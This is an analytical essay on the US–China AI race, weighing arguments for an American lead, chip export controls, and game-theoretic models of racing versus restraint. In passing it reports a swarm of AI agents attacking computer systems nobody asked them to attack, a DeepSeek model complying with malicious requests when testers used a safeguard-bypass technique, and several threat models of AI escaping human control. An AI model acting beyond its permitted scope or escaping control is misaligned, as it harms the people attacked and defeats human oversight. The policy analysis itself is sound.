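In early 2025, Amodei responded to DeepSeek's r1 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which called for stricter limits on China's access to chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China; if not, it would be unipolar, at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

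Amodei also doubted that a bipolar world would stay balanced. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably devote more talent and money to military uses, and it has a large industrial base. If so, a truce that froze AI at parity might leave the United States weaker overall. His argument is about power, and he didn't claim in the essay that a lead would make AI safer.

Anthropic has since made both arguments. Its co-founder Clark (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America had to win the race but also had to deal with the technology's risks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful safety work, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants the United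 States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when America is far ahead.

Part of Anthropic's case is that Chinese AI companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings make a Chinese lead look more dangerous, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful.

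By September 2026, Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make AI systems do what people intend. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to their pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

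*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. On this view, parity is the most dangerous condition, because a country level with its rival has no time to spare for safety, and the remedy is to widen the gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

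The current lead may be too short for this plan. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. Unless the true lead is much longer than several months, it would cover only part of the slowdown. For the rest, the United States would have to widen its lead or get China to agree to slow down too.

It also matters how a country widens its lead, because only slowing its rival lets it wait longer without falling behind. Suppose the United States could build dangerously powerful AI in 24 months and China could do so in 30. The United States can wait until month 30 without losing first place. If it speeds up and could finish in 18 months, its lead doubles from 6 months to 12, but it still can't wait past month 30. If it delays China by 12 months instead, it can wait until month 42.

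Racing ahead therefore adds no time. It might still help, because researchers would have advanced models to study for more of the time available. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But slowing China down is a far better way to gain time than speeding America up.

A leader that slows down until its lead is gone ends up level with its rival, which is the position it was trying to avoid, and both sides then have more powerful AI. It therefore needs either a lead longer than its slowdown or an agreement with the follower before the lead runs out. A six-month lead may allow less than six months of slowdown, since some of Gan's followers closed a gap of that size in less time.

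### Widening the gap with chip controls

Export controls on AI chips are attractive because they are meant to slow China down without speeding America up. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, said that AI leadership depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China lags meaningfully only in computing power.

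The gap in chips could become very large. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. Amodei doubts that smuggling could make up the difference. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, which he values at about $1 billion. Smugglers could hide a trade of that size, but hiding one of $100 billion would be much harder.

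The existing export controls have gaps. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The company wants the American government to close the gaps, punish this kind of distillation and promote exports of American AI.

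Some people who want America to win do not support strict controls. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measures success by market share, which is a reason to sell more to China. Amodei, speaking at the same event, said that chips might be America's only remaining advantage. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* mentions a report from May 2026 that the United States had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. Such sales could increase American companies' market share while reducing the country's lead in AI, so a government has to decide which kind of lead it wants.

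Critics also argue that the controls backfire. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that they may be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers have found ways to do more with limited computing power. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described Chinese companies turning to better algorithms and engineering because they were short of chips. Many of their models, for example, use only some of their parameters at a time, which reduces costs.

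Amodei replies that American companies will soon use the same methods on many more chips. Anthropic adds that finding new methods takes many experiments, which also require chips. Efficiency therefore increases the value of computing power and can't replace it. This reply is good if discoveries spread, but weaker if Chinese companies keep theirs secret. Anthropic itself observes that these companies seem to be moving away from publishing their best models.

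Executives at China's leading labs say a shortage of chips is holding them back, which is fairly good evidence that the export controls are working for now. It is harder to know whether the controls will speed up China's own chip industry in the long run. Anthropic sees little sign of this, and notes that China's big state chipmaking programmes began years before the controls.

A country can also respond to controls by becoming more hostile. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has limited time to act, and cites a report that China might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. Amodei's hope that a temporary lead could become a lasting one gives China more reason to worry. A limited lead that America promised to use for safety would be less threatening, if China believed the promise.

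### Whether the leader would slow down

A leader might use its time to get further ahead. If the dominance argument is right, it should, so people who make both arguments need to explain why racing would stop being the best choice once the country was far enough ahead. One possible reason is that extending a long lead gains the country little, while moving fast is still dangerous. That is plausible if a second year of lead is worth less than the first, but not if AI has what Goldstein and Salib call momentum.

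Another difficulty is that a country can have a lead without any one of its companies having a lead over the others. If China were two years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic could still be level with each other, and the pressure to cut corners would then continue inside the United States. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and accused them of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself.

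Amodei's plan to pace the frontier includes common limits for companies in democratic countries, and Amodei says some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. The sequel proposes legislation with mandatory testing, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. If companies don't slow down voluntarily, the argument that a lead improves safety depends on the government making them slow down.

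Some advocates of racing would oppose that too. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump's view that winning comes first. A slowdown shorter than the lead would leave America in front, but a government that overestimated its lead could slow down too much. Lighter measures carry less of this risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that even the next round of proposals, such as outside safety audits and chip location checks, would set America back very little.

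Even a leader that used its time well would eventually have to live with the follower's AI. Amodei proposes that democracies share chips with each other and keep them from adversaries. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* responds that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten countries inside and outside the coalition. Falling further behind could also make the follower more reckless. Amodei answers that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This may be true of cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, but it is less clear that defences would arrive in time against every kind of accident or weapon.

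### If nobody wins for good

The dominance argument is simplest when the race has one winner who keeps the prize, but even Anthropic rejects the idea of a finishing line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. It distinguishes between developing the best models, adopting AI at home, supplying it to the rest of the world and staying politically stable through the economic changes. Each country could lead in some of these. Bauschard adds that an American company might release the best model one month and a Chinese company a better one the next. Bauschard thinks security depends instead on a specific and lasting difference in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or repair.

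If leads are temporary, losing one round is less disastrous and there is less reason to race whatever the risks. A lead also adds less to safety, because a country that slows down today may need to do so again with a later generation of AI. Amodei would reply that AI that builds better AI could make a lead permanent. This is possible, but it supports keeping a lead only if the leader doesn't stop for too long, because stopping also halts the self-improvement that was supposed to make the lead last.

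Whether leads last also affects the claim that the United States should negotiate from far ahead. A follower has good reason to accept a deal early if it expects to fall further behind, but would rather wait if it expects to catch up, however large the gap is today. To get better terms from China, the United States would therefore have to convince it that the gap will stay wide or grow, but that belief is also the most likely to make China fear it is running out of time to act.

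## The case that a shared risk of catastrophe makes restraint self-interested

A third group of writers doubts the assumption behind the case for racing, that the winner gets something worth having. If the winning AI escapes human control, or if the race leads to nuclear war, the leading country suffers the same catastrophe as its rival. Even a government that cared only about its own country would then want to hold back if its rival did too, which makes the contest a trust dilemma.

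The case for restraint doesn't require anyone to put humanity first. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk destroying the atmosphere with the first atomic test, but they set his view aside because they think ordinary national self-interest is enough.

### Two assumptions and three dangers

Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states know this and act as defensive realists, meaning that they put their own survival first and seek power mainly to protect it. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to bring three dangers.

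The first risk is war. If superintelligence could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the energy, buildings and supply chains it would need. Or China might think its chances of winning were good enough that it would rather compete than attack.

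That last possibility requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. A long lead would allow that time, but it is also what would most tempt China to attack. Protecting the leading model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, presents a similar problem. It keeps China from erasing the lead by stealing them, but gives China more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too, so losing control of it would be about as bad as losing to China. Katzke and Futerman also think that AI would have to improve extremely fast to create such a large advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Their argument about how bad loss of control would be is convincing, but they take no position on how likely it is. They show only that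 it is more likely if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't.

The third danger is concentrated power. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their own country as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Racing makes this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little democratic oversight. This is a strong objection if the aim of racing is to defend liberal democracy, but a weaker one for an authoritarian government or for people who expect to hold the power themselves.

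All three dangers come from building superintelligence at all, so they reduce the payoff of racing alone as well as the payoff of a mutual race. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but the result depends heavily on the second assumption, that states are purely defensive. A purely defensive state wants to win only to stop its rival from winning, so it gains nothing by racing once the rival has stopped, and even a small risk is enough reason to keep the truce. A state that wants dominance for its own sake would weigh the benefit of winning against the risk.

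### How much risk is enough

A simple calculation shows how large the risk has to be for a state that does want to win. Let a lasting truce be worth 0, winning 1, and ruin −*D*. A state that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back wins with probability 1 − *p* and ruins both countries with probability *p*. Breaking the truce is then worth (1 − *p*) − *pD*, which is negative if

*p* > 1/(1 + *D*).

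If ruin is as bad as winning is good, the risk of ruin has to exceed 50 percent before the state prefers to keep the truce. That threshold falls to 10 percent if ruin is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Rivals who think a catastrophe is unlikely can therefore still be in a trust dilemma.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, because a state whose rival has stopped isn't going to lose. The severity of defeat is prominent in the case for racing, but it can't by itself make a state break a truce that its rival is keeping. It does affect how sure the state must be that its rival is keeping the truce.

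Suppose that if both states race, each is equally likely to finish first, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The table shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back is the better choice.

| Risk that the winner's AI ruins both | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −1 | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −3 |
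|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

At a risk of 11 percent, the game is already a trust dilemma, but a state would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 30 percent, it could hold back even if it thought the rival was more likely than not to cheat. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that verification need not be perfect. The worse a mutual race is compared with a mutual truce, the less confidence each side needs.

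They also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival builds superintelligence anyway. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own system. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It goes ahead because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent. Its decision depends on what it believes about China, even though it would be happy for nobody to build superintelligence.

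### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Like the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, these calculations assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows how much this assumption matters for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. At a meeting organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, some participants described the decision to start this process as a prisoner's dilemma and others disagreed. To see who was right, Conitzer gives each player a benefit of 1 for starting the process and assumes that each process started causes expected damage *r* to both players.

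If the damage from each process adds up, two processes cause 2*r* in damage. When *r* is below one half, both players start and are better off than if neither had. Between one half and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so neither should start, whatever the other does. There is no trust dilemma at any level of risk.

At the other extreme, a second process adds no risk, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Both players should then start if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, the game is a trust dilemma, in which neither player wants to start alone but each benefits from starting once the other has.

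Conitzer suspects the truth lies somewhere in between. Suppose a second process adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between two-thirds and 1, and a trust dilemma when *r* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. The trust dilemma covers a wider range of risks when the second process adds less damage. If the second process adds a lot of damage and the danger is great, a state should stop even if its rival doesn't.

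Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium of such a game, since the natural default is not to start. His example is two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, either one's candles will burn it down. If one neighbour lights candles, the other may as well too. Conitzer's best explanation for how both came to light them is habit. They used to light tiny, harmless candles. Now the shops sell only large ones, but each still expects the other to carry on. AI developers may likewise keep pushing ahead because everyone always has.

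If habit sustains the race, a clear change in the danger could end it, because each side would have a reason to expect the other to reconsider. But rival AI projects are hard to observe, so neither side could easily check whether the other had reconsidered.

### If winning isn't decisive

Racing is also less attractive if a narrow lead would not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be. They suggest that a country whose AI was at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would have to maintain a large gap while its rival tried to copy, steal or sabotage its work. As of 2025, they wrote, people generally rated AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 would keep out a capable state that had made the theft a top priority.

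An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might put one country far ahead before its rivals could catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely.

This argument is in some tension with *The Manhattan Trap*, because the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are greatest if superintelligence is decisive. If it can't overcome a nuclear deterrent, China has less reason to attack an American project, and an AI that escaped might be less able to defeat the country that built it. So the two arguments can't both count in full against racing. Together they form a dilemma instead. If superintelligence is decisive, building it is extremely dangerous, and if it isn't, winning is worth much less. An advocate of racing can escape the dilemma by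 arguing that AI could be strong enough to defeat a rival and still be safe to own. People who want a long lead hope to achieve roughly this by using part of the lead to work on safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing undermines this hope. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI, and to get help from it, before a more capable one brings the next set of risks. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

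Even AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would pose other risks, including a dictator's misuse of it, a preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to machines because every organisation that kept humans in charge fell behind. Laws and treaties can reduce these risks, but they take time to make, and a faster race doesn't speed them up.

These arguments don't settle what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on that, because they consider the premise unrealistic. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, both by frightening it and by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they didn't think the United States and China were racing to AGI yet, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, America's choice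 affects which equilibrium the two countries reach. If China has already decided to race, much of the argument no longer applies.

### Restraint without a treaty

In a single-choice game, a state has to decide whether to trust its rival and can't revise that decision later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can watch each other and change their choices at any time. The rivals are two companies, each choosing a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a sprint. A company's capability is the running total of its speed, so a company that sprints for two years gains 2 units, and if it then pauses, its capability stays the same.

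Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which stays the same or grows as the distance increases. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the AI that already exists remains dangerous until the threshold catches up. If the threshold rises half a unit a year and the more capable AI is 1 unit above it, that takes two years.

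A company's profits grow at rate *α* per unit of capability it gains and shrink at a smaller rate, *β*, per unit its rival gains. Two companies that advance at the same pace therefore both earn more.

Racing adds 1 − *g* more units of capability a year than pacing along the threshold at speed *g*. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the companies won't pace forever. But a leader whose rival will always race would give up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* by slowing down, since its rival would keep advancing. If the hazard is lower than that, the leader races too.

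Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The two comparisons then give three regions. The table uses values from one of their examples, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The companies start level with each other, at the safety threshold, and the values are multiples of their current profit rate.

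| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

The middle region resembles a trust dilemma. Both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever. In the top region, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

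When racing is the only equilibrium in the table, the companies are also better off racing, though the public, whose losses they ignore, may not be. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the hazard is greater or the companies are more patient. Patience helps when the hazard rises with distance, because patient companies give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

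Under the pacing strategy, a company's move depends on whether it is behind, ahead or tied. A follower always sprints until it catches up, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the frontier. The leader may sprint a little further, but then stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. A leader already at the threshold can advance as fast as safety does while the follower closes the gap. Tied companies sprint when below the threshold, move along it once they reach it, and pause if they are a little above it.

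If companies are too far above the threshold, the strategy has them sprint again, because a pause would take so long to make AI safe that the lost growth and the danger while waiting would outweigh its benefits. A leader in a similar position may race forever. So even companies that are willing to pace themselves have to start before AI gets too far ahead of safety.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to the United States and China. First, under the pacing strategy, a leader that stops lets its rival catch up, which people who want America to keep its lead hope to avoid. Second, the model has no point at which one side wins outright. A lead brings higher profits but never the power to disarm the other side, which is the prize that worries governments most.

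Rivalry between states is also probably closer to zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If we represent this by raising *β* from 1 to 1.9 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper one stays at 1. When rivals' gains nearly cancel out, racing together achieves very little, so even a small risk makes pacing worthwhile. But a country that slows down still falls behind a determined racer. Intense rivalry therefore widens the region in which the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

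### When progress is hidden

So far each company has been able to see the other's capability at once, but AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a model is deployed, during which the rival can't see it and it brings neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly sprints can now build a lead of 1 − *g* times the delay before its rival reacts. The rival may race in response, but the cheat keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until disaster strikes.

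In the middle row of the table, the hazard jumps to 0.75 above the threshold and stays there. Pacing is worth 0.40, and cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival responds immediately. As the rival's response is delayed, the value of cheating rises towards 0.44, reaching 0.40 at a delay of about 0.27 years, or roughly three months, if the model's unit of time is a year. With any longer delay, hidden progress turns something like a trust dilemma into something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would cheat even though both would be better off pacing.

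The exact figure means little, since it depends on made-up growth and discount rates. The more important result is that the tolerable delay varies with the danger. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because the danger alone deters cheating. Between the cutoffs, whether pacing can survive depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so transparency can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it.

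Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. An equivalent evaluator for governments would have to see inside the other country's most secret projects. Fudenberg and Koh also study the speed of monitoring in another model, *Racing to Ruin*, in which a company that stops can't start again.

### What leaders believe

Roussel and colleagues point out that restraint depends on the risk leaders perceive, not the actual risk. Both governments have to perceive it, because one government can't stop the race alone.

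Sceptics argue that leaders won't take the risk seriously enough, and Rendall and colleagues, who favour restraint, supply much of the evidence. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has experience of it. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want, and has cited the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

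Other leaders might accept the danger, as the Lowy Institute article predicts states will. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

One reply is that the perceived risk is rising. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of how researchers and the public view the risk, but much weaker evidence of how the present White House does, since most of it predates Trump's return to office.

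A better reply is that restraint can serve leaders' interests even if they think disaster is unlikely. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe on this scale. A president who accepted that estimate, and who considered ruin 9 times as bad as victory was good, would be at or above the threshold for restraint. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

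Leaders who dismiss superintelligence altogether have no reason to race for it, and Rendall and colleagues note that such complacency may also make a preventive war less likely. The hard case is a leader who believes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to dominate the world but easy to control. *The Manhattan Trap* addresses this combination of beliefs and shows that such a leader is risking a great deal on being able to control superintelligence. It can't show that taking this risk is irrational, because Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely control is to fail.

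Suppose a leader thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, scoring both at −9, and the risk of ruin is 20 percent. This leader still prefers a truce to winning alone, but must be 80 percent sure that the rival is keeping the truce before doing the same. A leader who scores defeat at −1 needs to be only 44 percent sure. More warnings about AI would lower the confidence required, and better evidence of what the rival is doing would help the leader reach it.

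## Does a closer race tempt states to sprint or to stop?

Goldstein and Salib's momentum argument assumes that a small lead is worth little when two countries are nearly level. But a standard tool of contest theory implies that a small advantage matters most at a tie. If so, a close race gives each country its strongest reason to sprint, though it may also give both their strongest reason to stop.

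### What a little extra lead is worth

A contest function is a formula for each side's odds of winning. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compared functions based on the ratio between the two sides' efforts with functions based on the difference. The difference version produces a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest where the sides are equal. Hirshleifer thought this version suited war better, because an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. He cited a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose curves were generally steepest near the point of equal forces.

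Roussel and colleagues use the logistic curve for AI. If Δ is a state's lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes, its chance of winning is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

The slope of this curve is *P*(1 − *P*)/σ. With σ = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at a tie and about 1.05 at a lead of 0.2. An extra 0.05 of lead therefore raises a tied state's chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent, but raises it only from 88 to 92 percent for a state already 0.2 ahead. In Goldstein and Salib's example, by contrast, the second 5 percent of lead was worth three times as much as the first.

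The two curves are compatible if they describe different kinds of victory. The logistic curve above assumes that a state wins by finishing ahead by any margin. Suppose instead that it wins only by finishing at least 0.3 ahead, because a smaller lead would leave the rival's defences intact. The same formula then applies with Δ − 0.3 in place of Δ. The table shows how many percentage points an extra 0.01 of lead adds to a state's chance of winning.

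| Current lead | If any lead wins | If only a lead of 0.3 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The last column has the shape Goldstein and Salib describe, flat at a tie and steeper as the lead grows. At a tie, each side has a 5 percent chance of a decisive win, and about 90 percent of the time neither side gets one. So Goldstein and Salib's premise is sound if a decisive advantage requires a large lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect.

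This argument is weaker if small leads grow, as they may when AI helps to build better AI. If any lead doubles each year and two years remain, an extra 0.01 today becomes 0.04 by the end. At a tie, that extra 0.01 then adds about 2.2 points instead of 0.5, close to the 2.5 points it adds under the ordinary logistic curve.

### Steepness and the chance of peace

Hirshleifer also showed that peace is possible under some curves but not others. If success depends on the ratio of efforts, two sides that spend nothing are never in equilibrium, because either could take the whole prize with the smallest effort. For AI, this would make a complete halt the easiest truce to exploit, since even a tiny secret project would have no competition.

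If success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain, and peace can hold if the curve linking that difference to the chance of winning is shallow enough. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 and the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. That unit is worth about 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by starting. Doubling the prize or the steepness of the curve would make starting worthwhile. Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one player makes any effort when chance plays a large or moderate part. When chance matters little and the curve is therefore steep, some players choose their effort at random.

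Steepness, or how much arriving early improves the chance of winning, can also matter a great deal for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that divide their computing power between research and other uses. The chance of winning the commercial prize follows a logistic curve in arrival dates, with a company that arrives a year before a rival having 2.5 times the rival's odds. At that steepness, the companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If early arrival counts half as much, they take 29 months and the chance falls to 49 percent. If it counts twice as much, they take under 15 months and the chance rises to 81 percent.

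These percentages describe a scenario. Gan chose the steepness that would make companies put half of their computing power into research, as the scenario assumed, rather than estimating it from data. The comparison shows how strongly the result depends on steepness, but not how steep the real curve is.

### Why level rivals spend more

In the ratio contest, the effect of closeness on effort takes only a few lines to work out. Let the prize be worth 1, and let one state's effort be *a* times as effective as the other's. If the stronger state spends *x* and the weaker spends *y*, the stronger wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*). Each keeps spending until another unit of effort would add exactly one unit of expected prize. Solving the two conditions together gives the same spending for both:

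*x* = *y* = *a*/(1 + *a*)².

When the two states are equally effective, each spends 25 percent of the prize's value, or half in total. When one is four times as effective, each spends 16 percent, and the total falls to 32 percent. The weaker state has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so more effort gains it little, and the stronger state doesn't need to work as hard.

After their spending, level states are left with 0.25 each. In the unequal contest, the stronger state is left with 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 and the weaker with 0.04. Risk-averse states with square-root utility would demand the same minimum shares at those odds, but the states here are indifferent to risk. They would accept less than their chance of winning because racing is expensive. A close race is the most expensive, so a truce saves the most when the rivals are level. This supports Goldstein and Salib without assuming that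 states are risk-averse.

Half the prize is probably too high a figure for AI, because all the spending in this model is wasted, whereas much of what countries spend on AI also produces useful technology. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, a survey of unequal contests by Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), notes that economists usually expect total spending to fall when players value the prize differently. But in an experiment by Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, reported in *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, total effort was greatest when abilities were unequal, because the weaker players responded aggressively.

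### When a laggard gives up

Research races last for years, and a competitor can drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes when a firm should do so. In its simplest model, two firms research at the same fixed speed, but one started slightly earlier. Either would make a profit alone, but both would expect to lose money if they competed until one made the discovery.

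A firm's prospects improve with experience, so the firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, so the follower will have to quit instead. The follower can foresee this and should quit at once, even if it is only a day behind.

This depends on the follower being unable to overtake. If the research has two stages, the follower has a reason to stay because it might get lucky in the first and become the favourite. It can also get ahead if the leader sees its progress only after a delay. In these versions, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. To stay in the race, the follower needs some hope of taking the lead, not just a chance of winning.

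Other models agree that competitors try harder near a tie. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, but when they added uncertainty about the technology in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tried harder than the follower, and effort increased as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise found that both firms step up their research when the follower catches up.

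If this is a good guide to AI, DeepSeek's r1 should have made both countries race harder, at least without an agreement. But a state is less likely to give up than a firm, because a firm that leaves a patent race stops losing money, while a state that leaves an AI race may face a rival with a decisive advantage.

A follower might also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which competitors can make risky moves. A follower that is not far behind stays in the contest, hoping that such a move will let it catch up. In AI, the risky move could be skipping safety work, and the leader would share the consequences.

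### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of the temptation to sprint comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0.

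A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

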